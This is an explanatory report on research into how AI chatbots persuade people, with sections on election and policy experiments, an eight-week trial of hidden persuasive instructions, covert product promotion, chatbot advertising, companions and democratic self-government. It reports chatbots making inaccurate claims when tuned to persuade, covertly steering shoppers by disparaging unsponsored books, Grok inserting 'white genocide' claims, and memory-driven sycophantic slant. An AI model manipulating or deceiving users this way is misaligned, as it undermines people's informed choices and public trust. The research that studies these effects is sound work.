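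The test against human persuaders also linked persuasion to the number of claims made. Slowing the AI down cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. People's ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100. Their sense that it understood them fell by only 7 points, and it seemed more human to them. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasion. Human persuaders who relied on stories or sympathetic listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

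None of this evidence fully isolates the effect of the claims. Slowing the AI down changed the length and timing of its messages as well as how much they contained. Lin and colleagues tested the effect more directly by forbidding some chatbots to use facts. In Canada, this cut the rise in support for Poilievre during the conversation from 7.2 percentage points to 2.5. But it made no clear difference to how many people said they would vote for Carney, or for either candidate in Poland.

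Chen and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against the explanation. They used the same instruction about facts and evidence as the British study and found no overall benefit. It made Claude and Grok more persuasive but nearly halved GPT-5's effect, from 20.4 to 11.0 percentage points. They also had another model rate almost 4,800 conversations for ten kinds of argument. Urging people to do something, such as call their representative, was associated with larger changes of opinion, but citing sources and numbers was not.

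That association may arise partly because a chatbot is more likely to suggest a phone call once someone has begun to agree. Newer models may also make many claims without being told to, in which case asking for more would add little. But neither point explains why GPT-5 did so much worse, and the best way to make a chatbot persuasive may depend on the model.

Changing someone's opinion is also different from getting them to act on it. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which conversations full of information were less effective at prompting political action, such as signing petitions. For the charity experiment, they therefore told the AI to give concrete facts about what a donation would achieve. People rated the AI higher than the canvassers on every technique the researchers asked about, including helping them plan to give and building up from small commitments.

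These results suggest that a chatbot doesn't need an emotional bond with someone or a detailed profile of them to change their opinion. A bond may still make it more persuasive. Participants talked for only minutes, with a chatbot they had no relationship with, about a subject someone else had chosen. None of these experiments tested a companion that participants had been using for a year.

### More claims and more mistakes

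Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims made by the chatbots, and it rated 81% of them as more accurate than inaccurate. Its ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of the claims.

The changes that made chatbots more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. Choosing replies with a reward model lowered accuracy by 2.2 percentage points in the freely available models. Training those models on earlier persuasive conversations made them more accurate but no more persuasive.

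The combined set-up, designed for maximum persuasion, made 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30% (almost seven) were inaccurate. The average chatbot in the study made 5.6 claims per conversation, of which 16% (about one) were inaccurate.

The inaccurate claims seem to be a side effect of making so many claims, rather than the reason people changed their minds. A model that has to keep producing claims may run out of accurate ones. David Rand, who worked on both 2025 studies, told Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*), "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." When the researchers told one large model to make up information, its claims became slightly less accurate but it was no more persuasive.

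In the election experiments, chatbots that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, even when explicitly told to be truthful. Gabriela Czarnek, one of the researchers, suggests in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads* that models reproduce a human pattern, since research in the United States has found that right-leaning voters share more misleading content. This is plausible, but the experiments didn't test where the errors came from.

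### Persuasion or manipulation

Participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). They could therefore have treated its arguments with suspicion, but they couldn't easily tell which claims were wrong. In the test against human persuaders, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relationship with whether people thought they had been lied to (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect relationship). People felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

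An honest mistake is not manipulation under the definition used here, so a chatbot that is told to use evidence and sometimes gets it wrong may not count as manipulative. The reward model is a clearer case because it selected replies only for their predicted effect on opinion, whether or not they were true. This closely matches Klenk's account of a manipulator as someone who doesn't care whether a method shows people good reasons.

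It is unclear whether overwhelming someone with true claims is manipulative. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three reasons why making more claims might be more persuasive. Each claim could add a little weight. More claims could make it more likely that one of them answers the person's particular doubt. Or people could take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong. The first two look like ordinary persuasion, while the third exploits a mental shortcut, but it isn't possible to tell from the data which of them apply.

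The AI's effect lasted better than the human persuaders' effect, with 14% remaining compared with 5%, though both figures are imprecise. Opinions that people form without much thought tend to fade faster, so this hints that the AI did not simply overwhelm people. A better test would give two groups the same claims, one at the AI's normal speed and the other with time to look each claim up.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

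The same method can also correct false beliefs. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published an experiment in *Science* with about 2,000 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each person described the theory and the evidence they found convincing, and GPT-4 argued against that evidence over three rounds of messages. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker rated 99% of a sample of the chatbot's claims as true, so a chatbot can be persuasive without the errors seen in the political experiments.

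This chatbot answered the exact points that each believer had raised, which any chatbot can do once a person has explained what they think. Most tailoring experiments instead give a model background information about a person. That difference may explain why the result seems at odds with the finding that tailoring adds little.

In experiments that Costello and colleagues released in 2026, GPT-4o increased belief in conspiracy theories when told to argue for them about as much as it reduced belief when told to argue against them. It was much worse at promoting the theories when instructed to use only accurate information.

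## How much chatbots persuade in everyday use

Experiments on persuasion guarantee that a persuasive conversation takes place. In ordinary life, few people ask a chatbot to argue with them about taxes. How far a chatbot shifts opinion across all its users therefore depends on how many of them meet its arguments, how often, and how much each encounter moves them:

average change per user = share of users reached × encounters per person reached × change per encounter

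If a persuasive conversation moved people 9 points on a 100-point scale, but only 2% of a chatbot's users ever had one, the average shift across all users would be 0.18 points. Passing remarks would produce the same average shift if 60% of users saw two each and each remark moved them 0.15 points. This calculation is only approximate, because effects fade and a tenth remark probably does less than the first.

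### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured all three parts of this formula in conditions close to everyday use. They built an assistant much like ChatGPT, with web search and voice, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota by email. Participants spent the first four weeks getting used to it, partly through paid tasks such as planning a trip. Those who already used another chatbot could import a summary of their preferences.

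The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, 1,422 of them used a version with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The chatbot was to do this only when the conversation offered a natural opening, such as a question about jobs, and then only once, in a sentence or two. The other two groups used the ordinary version. At the end, one of these two groups, with 632 people, also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly challenged their view.

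Basic income should have been an easy subject for the hidden arguments, because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it fits naturally into conversations about money, work and AI. An AI company might also want to promote it. Sam Altman, for example, chairs a non-profit that has studied it as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

| | Eight weeks of hidden arguments | One open conversation |
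|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude (SD) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in a hypothetical vote (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |

The open conversation was about ten times as effective as eight weeks of hidden arguments. The true effect of the hidden arguments could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 0.069 standard deviations. The result counts as statistically significant because the researchers had planned to test only for movement in the intended direction. A test for movement in either direction would have been right at the usual threshold. No weekly survey during the eight weeks found a clear effect.

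Velez and colleagues estimated the effect on a vote by counting people who supported a basic income of $1,500 a month as voting for it, and people who were neutral or opposed as voting against it. The hidden arguments moved 1% of people to the intended side, but the data are compatible with anything from a shift of 1.6 points away from that side to 3.7 points toward it. This range rules out an effect near 21 points, but it includes effects that could decide a close referendum.

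The vote estimate also combines people whom the assistant pushed in opposite directions. A company that wanted basic income to pass could gain votes only from people who didn't already support it, so the result might move less than the estimate suggests.

### Why the effect was so small

Many people never came across the hidden arguments. Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the group to encounter them, but after five weeks the assistant had mentioned basic income to only a third. For all three groups, the researchers then added an economics story to the daily news page and suggested economic topics on the home screen. By the end, 60% of the group had seen at least one mention. The assistant had raised the subject in only about 3.4% of its conversations with them.

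We can estimate the effect on those who were exposed by assuming that the other 40% were unaffected:

0.034 / 0.60 ≈ 0.057 SD

The researchers' estimate is slightly higher, at 0.068 SD, because they counted only people with whom the assistant had argued its assigned side. Some of its mentions of basic income were too balanced to count. By either estimate, the effect on an exposed person was less than a fifth of the effect of one open conversation. If the assistant had reached everyone and worked equally well on each of them, the tenfold gap would still have been more than fivefold, so the low number of people reached explains less than half of it.

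Most of the difference must therefore come from what happened once the subject came up. In a typical conversation with the hidden chatbot, the sentences that mentioned basic income came to about 54 words, compared with 212 with the open one. The open chatbot could also answer objections, while the hidden one was supposed to make its point and move on. Making more of these brief remarks didn't seem to help. The researchers used people's earlier conversations to predict how many openings each person would provide. The third predicted to provide the most heard more than twice as many arguments as the third predicted to provide the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

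Some of the gap is probably also due to the effect fading over time, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately. Among people who had given the assistant an opening in the 24 hours before the final survey, the estimated effect on those exposed was 0.14 SD, twice the overall figure. These people may have differed from the rest in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

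An earlier test on the same platform shows that a hidden instruction can be more persuasive when the conversation is certain to happen. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which had secretly been told either to defend social media's effects on mental health or to give a balanced account. Participants who got the one-sided version became 0.17 SD more favourable to social media. The difference was 0.10 SD after three weeks and had almost disappeared after nine.

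People rarely bring up politics with chatbots unless they are paid to. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. About 0.5% concerned elections or voting, and 0.01% asked for a recommendation on how to vote. These percentages understate how many people discuss politics with a chatbot over a longer period, because each person has many conversations. The people who received the hidden arguments averaged 65 conversations each over the eight weeks. If 0.5% of conversations were about elections and these were spread evenly across users, someone with 65 conversations would have a 28% chance of having at least one. In practice, election conversations are probably concentrated among people who follow politics closely, who tend to be the hardest to persuade.

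### Steering that users notice

Participants who received hidden arguments were slightly more likely than those with the ordinary assistant to say that their assistant was biased (by 0.12 SD) and that it was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD). They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company that used hidden arguments could drive users away. The participants did not use the assistant measurably less, but they were paid for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, an incentive that ordinary users lack.

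A company could reach more people by having its chatbot bring up a topic unprompted, but users would soon notice. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations, including ones about baseball and sinus treatments. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation. The episode showed that a person with access to a chatbot's instructions can change what it tells a huge number of people at once. The claims were so out of place that they made the news, and nobody seems to have measured whether they changed any minds.

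The field experiment tested a much subtler form of persuasion, though subtler ones are possible. It used only a written instruction, whereas a company could train a model to be persuasive, have it draw on biased sources, or tilt its answers on many subjects in the same political direction. In other respects the experiment probably made persuasion easier than it would normally be, since the researchers chose a subject on which people didn't hold firm opinions and then encouraged them to talk about the economy.

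### Would a companion be more persuasive?

People spend far more time on a companion app than users spent with this assistant. Those who received hidden arguments had about eight conversations a week. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Character.AI's chief executive told a bankruptcy court that active users spend about 120 minutes a day on the app. The company was looking for a buyer at the time, and it is unclear from its filing whether the figure dates from before it stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats. Even half that time would be seven hours a week.

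A chatbot playing a character can also bring up more subjects without seeming out of place. An assistant that mentioned basic income while helping with a spreadsheet would seem odd, but someone who talks every night to a character written as a retired union organiser expects to hear about wages.

Reaching every user with hidden arguments would not be enough for a companion to match the effect of the open conversation, because those arguments had so little effect even on the people who heard them. The companion would also have to argue at greater length or influence the user more each time it argued.

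Repetition may also give companions an advantage, because they can return to a subject before the effect of the last conversation has worn off. In the British study of 707 political issues, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. If 40% carried over every month and the effects simply added up, one persuasive conversation a month would eventually produce about 1.7 times the effect of a single conversation (1/(1 − 0.4)). But the field experiment showed no sign that effects add up, at least for brief remarks.

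Trust might make each argument more effective. In the field experiment, hidden arguments moved people who had trusted the assistant beforehand by 0.060 SD and those who hadn't by 0.021 SD, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Trusting a useful assistant is also different from being attached to a companion, and no published trial seems to have directly tested whether an emotional bond makes a chatbot more persuasive.

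The closest available experiment tested a friendly manner rather than a bond with the user. In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 people in Britain read about an invented city's flood defences and then talked to an assistant that argued against the experts' recommended budget. For some people, the assistant added greetings, praise and emojis. This made it less persuasive by about 7 points on a 100-point scale of confidence in the experts. Explaining the arguments in terms of the person's job or hobbies had a similar effect. An assistant that did both was about as persuasive as one that did neither.

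None of these changes clearly affected people's decisions about the budget. In every group, more than half of those who had first approved it changed their minds. So the assistant's arguments influenced many people even when it showed no warmth, and the emojis may just have made the assistant seem less competent.

Two longer studies suggest that closeness can develop quickly, even with a fairly ordinary chatbot. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) asked 992 people to talk to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. How close they felt to it depended more on repeated use than on whether it had any information about them. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave a new, generic chatbot to 110 people who already had AI companions. By the third week, they saw it much as they saw their own companions.

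Participants in the field experiment may therefore also have formed some attachment to the assistant after using it for 12 weeks. If so, the attachment didn't make the hidden arguments very effective. A better test would assign people to a warm or a cool chatbot for a month, as Kirk and colleagues did, and then have both versions argue for the same policy. The warm one might persuade people more because they value its opinion, or less because they resent campaigning from a chatbot they see as a friend.

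### When the user asks for a recommendation

Chatbots have much less difficulty reaching people who are shopping, because someone who asks a chatbot what to buy has already raised the subject and wants its opinion. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose one book from a catalogue of about 5,500 to receive after the study. The researchers had randomly picked a fifth of the books to be "sponsored", so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

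| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that listed sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

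The detection score is the share of the books a person named as promoted that really were sponsored, averaged across people. People who noticed no bias scored zero.

Replacing the search engine with a chatbot made no clear difference to the share of people who chose a sponsored book, but that share more than doubled when the chatbot was told to sell. The result was similar for all five language models tested, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

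The chatbots praised the sponsored books and talked down the others by describing them flatly or adding warnings. Shoppers were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the chatbots did more of this. The researchers didn't control which tactics the chatbots used, so this doesn't prove that the tactics caused the choices. Still, criticising a book only because it isn't sponsored fits the definition of manipulation used here, since the shopper takes the criticism for honest advice and has little chance to check it.

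People who saw labels chose sponsored books only 5.7 percentage points less often, a difference that could be due to chance. The labelled and secretive versions ran about two weeks after the other three, so comparisons between the two sets aren't strictly randomised. Shoppers can learn from a label that someone has paid for a book to appear, but not that the chatbot is being unfair to the alternatives.

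Salvi and colleagues also offered people a dollar in place of their book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no clear difference between the groups. The researchers take this as a sign that the chatbots had created real interest, but most people preferred the dollar, so they can't have cared very much which book they got. In the three persuasion groups, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points after people learned which books were sponsored.

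Chatbots can sway people's investment choices even when one option is plainly better. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) offered people two virtual index funds, one strictly better than the other. A chatbot that promoted the better fund increased the share of people who chose it by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund reduced that share by almost 30 points. The chatbot was just as effective when people were told that it came from a bank with an interest in the outcome. Paid human advisers also steered people, but less effectively.

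These effects are far larger than that of the hidden political arguments, though they are not directly comparable. Choosing between unfamiliar books or funds doesn't require anyone to give up an opinion, and the chatbot describes the options just before the decision, so its influence has no time to fade. This influence may also cost people money in real shops. In an experiment described in ProMarket, people who took shopping advice from conversational AI tended to spend more without getting better products.

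### Advertisements in chatbots

The advertisements now in ChatGPT are more like the neutral listings in the book experiment than the sales pitch. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) states that the company labels them, keeps them visually separate from the answer and does not let them influence it. When the test began in February 2026, OpenAI excluded users it believed to be under 18 and kept advertisements away from sensitive subjects such as health and politics.

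OpenAI can choose advertisements using much more information than a search engine gets from a few keywords. It matches them to the current conversation and, depending on the user's settings, to earlier ones, though advertisers don't see the conversations. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes how a language model interprets what the user wants across several messages and an auction then helps decide which advertisement appears.

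ChatGPT's advertising business has grown quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put advertising revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August, or roughly a dollar a year for each weekly user. By late October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. OpenAI also plans to explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with users. That could mean a harmless feature such as a booking button, or advertising closer to the conversation itself. The book experiment suggests why advertisers might want the latter. The share of people choosing a sponsored book rose by 34 percentage points when the chatbot promoted those books instead of just listing them first.

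Companion app companies may be under more pressure to make money from advertising. Rijo reports that Character.AI's monthly advertising revenue rose from about $0.5 million in July 2025 to $2.5 million in August 2026. By then advertising made up nearly half of the company's income, but the company was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Character.AI sold these ads through outside networks. A character that recommended a product during a conversation would be much more like the persuasive chatbot in the book experiment, except that the user might already be attached to it.

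## What this means for collective self-government

Collective self-government means citizens form their own judgements about public matters and act on them together, for instance by voting, campaigning or arguing at a town meeting. Experiments on feeds and chatbots mostly measure effects on individuals, such as how long someone stays on an app or whether they change their mind about a tax. Four arguments, about attention, autonomy, civic ties and power, connect these findings to democracy, and each depends on factual claims that could be false.

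### Shared attention

In 1971 Herbert Simon, an economist and computer scientist, pointed out that information uses up the attention of whoever receives it, so a society with plenty of information will be short of attention. James Williams, a philosopher who used to work on advertising at Google, applied this idea to apps and feeds in *Stand Out of Our Light* (2018). He argues that people who are constantly distracted may gradually stop pursuing their longer-term goals and eventually lose the habit of reflecting on what those goals should be. This worries him more than the occasional wasted evening, and he thinks it can happen to whole societies too.

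A town with leaking water mains has to notice the problem, choose a remedy and check over several years that someone has carried it out. If residents never think about the mains at the same time, or forget them within a week, officials are under little pressure to finish the job. Showing that engagement-optimised systems harm collective self-government therefore requires evidence that they scatter or shorten public attention, and that problems go unsolved as a result.

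Public attention seems to move on faster than it used to. Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues reported in 2019 that a hashtag in Twitter's top 50 stayed there for an average of 17.5 hours in 2013 and 11.9 hours in 2016. But they found a similar acceleration in the phrases used in a century of books, so ranked feeds can't be the whole explanation.

News of big events still reaches nearly everyone. *How Americans Followed the 2026 Midterm Results* (Matsa, 2026) reports that 90% of Americans had heard about the results and that most had looked for them. But an election is an easy test of public attention, because campaigns and news outlets spend months reminding people about it, which they don't do for routine matters such as water mains.

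Leaving social media does not automatically free people's attention for politics. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Americans to give up Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterms, and those who did ended up knowing less about the news. Scattered attention could plausibly lead to neglected problems, but nobody seems to have measured this link.

### Votes as consent

A patient who agrees to an operation because the surgeon lied about the alternatives hasn't really consented. The autonomy argument applies the same reasoning to elections. A government gets its authority partly from voters' judgement, so votes that result from manipulation give it less authority. The political scientist Robert Dahl made the related argument that democracy requires citizens to have adequate and equal opportunities to work out which choices would serve their interests.

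A voter deceived by a chatbot has a grievance even if the election result stays the same. But to undermine the authority of the whole election, the influence must exploit weaknesses in people's judgement, reach many voters and change how they vote. Chatbots tuned to persuade make false claims that listeners fail to spot, but in the field experiment on basic income, eight weeks of hidden arguments shifted a hypothetical vote by only about one percentage point.

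Voters may also have less independent judgement to lose than the argument assumes. In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argue that most people vote based on social identity and party loyalty, then adopt opinions to match. If they are right, manipulation by chatbots would add another flaw to an already imperfect process. Elections would still let people remove a government without violence, which requires less of voters than judging policy carefully does.

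A losing party might also misuse the argument by claiming that chatbots had manipulated the winner's supporters and that their votes should therefore count for less. Concern for autonomy is a reason to restrain manipulators, but it can't justify giving anyone's vote less weight.

### Choirs, clubs and companions

Alexis de Tocqueville, a French aristocrat who toured the United States in 1831, noticed that Americans readily formed associations to build churches, found schools and campaign against drink. He thought these groups taught people to cooperate with their equals, and that citizens who withdrew into private life would leave the government free to manage everything for them.

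The political scientist Robert Putnam argued that Americans were losing the habit of joining groups. Between 1980 and 1993 the number of bowlers rose by 10%, while the number who bowled in leagues fell by 40%. In *Bowling Alone* (2000) he distinguished ties between similar people from ties that bridge social divides. He guessed that television and other electronic entertainment accounted for perhaps a quarter of the decline in civic life.

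AI companions could do more damage than television, because they supply some of what people join groups for. A lonely person who joins a choir gets company once a week, but also meets people who vote for another party or disagree about the Christmas programme. A companion app offers company every night without bringing the user into contact with people who disagree.

The time people spend with AI companions can weaken democracy only if some of it comes from groups such as choirs, and not just from television or scrolling. There is little evidence on whether it does. In one trial, adults who gave up AI assistants for two weeks saw more of other people. In another, adults who talked to an agreeable chatbot for three weeks spent as much time with others as before. Neither trial measured how many meetings people attended or how often they talked to someone who disagreed with them. In Britain,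 only 4% of adults used AI for company every day in 2025, so any effect on such groups as a whole is probably still small.

Even if AI companions lead people to spend less time in clubs, self-government may not suffer. The economist Benjamin Olken compared Indonesian villages with better and worse television reception. Those with better reception had fewer social groups, and people attended fewer meetings, but he found no sign that they were governed worse.

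Voluntary associations may also be a poor place to learn to disagree. Diana Mutz, who studies political communication, found that Americans hear more opposing views at work than in voluntary groups, whose members tend to be alike. People might therefore lose more exposure to opposing views when they ask a general-purpose assistant instead of colleagues than when they talk to a companion instead of joining a choir. And associations don't always support democracy. Shanker Satyanath and colleagues found that the Nazi Party recruited members faster in Weimar German towns with more clubs.

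### Conversations that no opponent hears

Louis Brandeis, a justice of the US Supreme Court, wrote in 1927 that if there is time to expose a falsehood through discussion, the remedy is more speech. That remedy works only if someone who disagrees can hear the falsehood. A candidate can watch a rival's television advertisement and answer it the same evening, but can't listen to what a chatbot tells a voter in private. A few companies run the assistants that most people use, so a change to one model could alter millions of conversations at once.

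The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that one person dominates another if they can interfere in the other's life whenever they like, even if they are kind and never do so. On that view, the owners of the main chatbots would have too much power over public opinion if they could steer it effectively and nobody could stop them, even if they had never abused that power.

Experience with older media shows that a medium's political effect depends on who owns it. Maja Adena and colleagues found that radio reduced support for the Nazis while the Weimar government controlled political broadcasts, and increased it after the Nazis took over the stations in 1933. In the United States, Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan estimated that Fox News raised the Republican vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points in towns where cable companies had introduced it by 2000, even though opponents could hear everything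 it broadcast.

Companies can also ask their users for political help. In 2015, when New York's mayor proposed to limit Uber's growth, the company added a feature to its app that showed passengers the long waits it said they would face and invited them to email the mayor. The city shelved the plan. TikTok was less successful in March 2024, when it urged American users to phone Congress about a bill that could ban it. The calls swamped some offices, but the committee considering the bill approved it 50 to 0. Users attached to GPT-4o campaigned to keep it even though OpenAI had not asked them to, so users of a companion app might be more committed than Uber's passengers if the company asked for their help.

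Owners face some limits. Employees can leak, rivals can advertise their own neutrality, and users notice clumsy steering, as they did when Grok brought up South Africa in conversations about baseball. But none of these would reliably expose a slight bias across many subjects.

### A thousand and one voters

A 1785 result by the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet helps explain why steering by a single system could matter more than ordinary mistakes. He imagined voters choosing between two options, one of which is right. If each voter independently has the same better-than-even chance of choosing correctly, a majority is more likely to be right than any one voter. As the group grows, the majority becomes almost certain to be right, because the voters' separate mistakes tend to cancel out.

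Take 1,001 voters who are each right with probability 0.55. At least 501 must choose correctly for the majority to be right. If C(1001, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* voters out of 1,001, then:

P(majority right) = sum over *k* from 501 to 1,001 of C(1001, *k*) × 0.55^*k* × 0.45^(1001 − *k*) ≈ 0.999

Suppose one system steers 100 of these voters to the wrong answer. The right answer still needs 501 votes, but they must all come from the other 901 voters, and 55% of 901 is about 496. The chance that the majority is right falls to about 37%. The table shows the effect of other forms of influence.

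| Influence on the voters | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| None | 99.9% |
| One system steers 100 voters to the wrong answer | 37% |
| Two rival systems steer 100 voters each, in opposite directions | 99.8% |
| 100 voters follow one adviser who is right 55% of the time | 72% |
| 100 voters follow one adviser who is right 95% of the time | 97% |

Nobody intends harm in the last two cases. An adviser who is right 55% of the time is as reliable as each voter, but when it is wrong, it is wrong for all 100 of them at once. Even an adviser who is right 95% of the time makes this majority slightly less reliable, although each person who follows it is far more likely to be right.

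With a very large electorate, the majority would be almost certainly right or almost certainly wrong, depending on the share of voters, *s*, whom the system steers to the wrong answer:

the majority is right if (1 − *s*) × 0.55 > 0.5, which means *s* < 9.1%

The example makes democracy look both more reliable and more fragile than it is. It assumes that there are two options and that one is right, but many elections depend partly on values or interests, so there may be no right answer for a majority to find. It also assumes that voters decide independently, whereas real voters share parties, newspapers and friends. Their mistakes already coincide, so a real majority was never 99.9% reliable.

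The steering is also unrealistically strong, because it works on everyone it reaches and meets no opposition. If a system instead lowered the share of voters who choose correctly by one percentage point, from 55% to 54%, the majority would still be right 99.4% of the time. A shift of that size would change the outcome only in a close contest.

The result also depends on how often voters are right without help. If each were right 51% of the time, the majority would be right 74% of the time. If 100 of them then followed an adviser who was right 95% of the time, the majority would be right about 95% of the time. A good shared source can therefore improve a badly informed public's decisions while making a well-informed public's decisions slightly less reliable.

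People may also not notice that they are all relying on one source. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, describe correlation neglect, the tendency to treat repeated information as independent confirmation. A voter who hears the same claim from a chatbot, a search summary and a neighbour might count it as three pieces of evidence, even though all three may have got it from the same model.

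### How many voters ask chatbots about politics

Estimates of how many people in the United States use AI for election information vary widely. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 people, in which 8% of adults were using chatbots for this information in mid-October. A survey by the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center found that 40% had used AI for election-related information. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* describes a May poll in which 15% of registered voters planned to seek political information from chatbots. These figures don't really measure the same thing, because the questions differed and "AI" covers more than chatbots.

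Among the 8% of U.S. adults who use AI chatbots for election information, 76% had looked up candidates' positions, 71% had checked claims they had heard elsewhere, and 40% had sought suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for (*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, 2026). That 40% is about 3% of all adults, or a third of the share that a system would have to steer completely in the jury example. Adults under 50 were nearly three times as likely as older adults to use chatbots for election information.

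*The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 15% of adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% a year earlier. Only 1% named them as their preferred source, and 65% never used them for news.

Many more people encounter AI without seeking it out. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) puts the share of Americans who say they see these summaries at least sometimes at 77%. Someone who types a candidate's name into a search engine may read an AI answer without thinking of it as using a chatbot. Anchor Change reports that one in five adults in Britain used a chatbot or AI search service to find information about the 2026 elections.

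Most people seem to use chatbots to look things up. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* classified 248,935 political messages from users and found that 64.7% sought information or an explanation, while most of the rest involved drafting text or working with documents. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes an analysis of two other collections of conversations, in which 5% to 18% of queries were political. Factual questions, such as when an election takes place, were much more common than requests for a judgement.

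Some voters ask AI systems for voting advice and get it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles who wanted to keep a Republican, Spencer Pratt, out of the final round of the mayoral election. Claude gave her links to voter guides and then advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over another candidate, Nithya Raman. Pratt lost, and Bass and Raman advanced to the final round.

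### What the answers are like

Chatbots are fairly reliable on questions about how to vote. Bode and Groome report that Kevin Greene of Princeton University found most answers about the time, place and manner of voting, and about eligibility, were accurate 92% to 95% of the time. Accuracy was consistently lower in Spanish than in English or Chinese, so some of the people who would benefit most from easy access to information get worse answers. An error rate of 5% to 8% may also be too high, because one wrong deadline can stop someone from voting.

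Chatbots don't always make it easy to check their answers. The States United Democracy Center examined nearly 1,000 AI answers about elections and found that fewer than half directed voters to their state's official election website.

AI services seem to be less accurate on local politics. The British think tank Demos asked AI services about three real Scottish constituencies, and Anchor Change reports that answers to 34% of the questions contained misinformation, including invented scandals and wrong election dates. Models have less material to draw on for a little-known local candidate than for a president. Voters also have the fewest other sources to compare in local contests.

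People can still learn from chatbots. In 2025 Lennart Luettgau and colleagues at the AI Security Institute reported randomised trials with 2,858 people in Britain, in which researching political issues with a chatbot improved knowledge about as much as searching the internet. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) concludes that such learning depends more on how far users engage and how capable they feel of understanding politics than on the chatbot's explanations.

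The answers also depend on who is asking. Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an audit that Princeton researchers ran in the last days before the midterms. They recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states and installed a browser extension that submitted political questions through each person's own account. Each question was submitted twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations switched on and twice with it off. Two other AI models then rated the answers from −3 (favouring the Democrats) to +3 (favouring the Republicans), without any label showing which answers had drawn on memory.

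With memory on, answers moved slightly towards the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations. The shift came from what the answers emphasised, and their sources and tone did not differ substantially. Only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate outright, both with memory on. The analysis is preliminary, and AI judges may be politically biased.

This kind of slant doesn't favour either party overall, so it is closer to sycophancy than to steering by an owner. But it makes steering harder to detect. Most audits question a model directly, without a user's history, and would miss anything that appears only in personalised answers. The Princeton method avoids this problem by using real accounts, although it needs volunteers willing to share their answers.

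### Reasons to be less worried

The effects measured so far in everyday use are small, and rival persuaders may largely cancel each other out, which is the best reason for calm. In the jury example, two systems that steer equal numbers of voters in opposite directions barely change the result. Parties, newspapers and advertisers have long competed in this way. Chatbots can also reduce disagreement. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) describes an experiment by Walter in which a six-minute conversation with GPT-4o brought Americans' views on support for Ukraine closer together. The effect was weaker a month later and appeared only in some participants.

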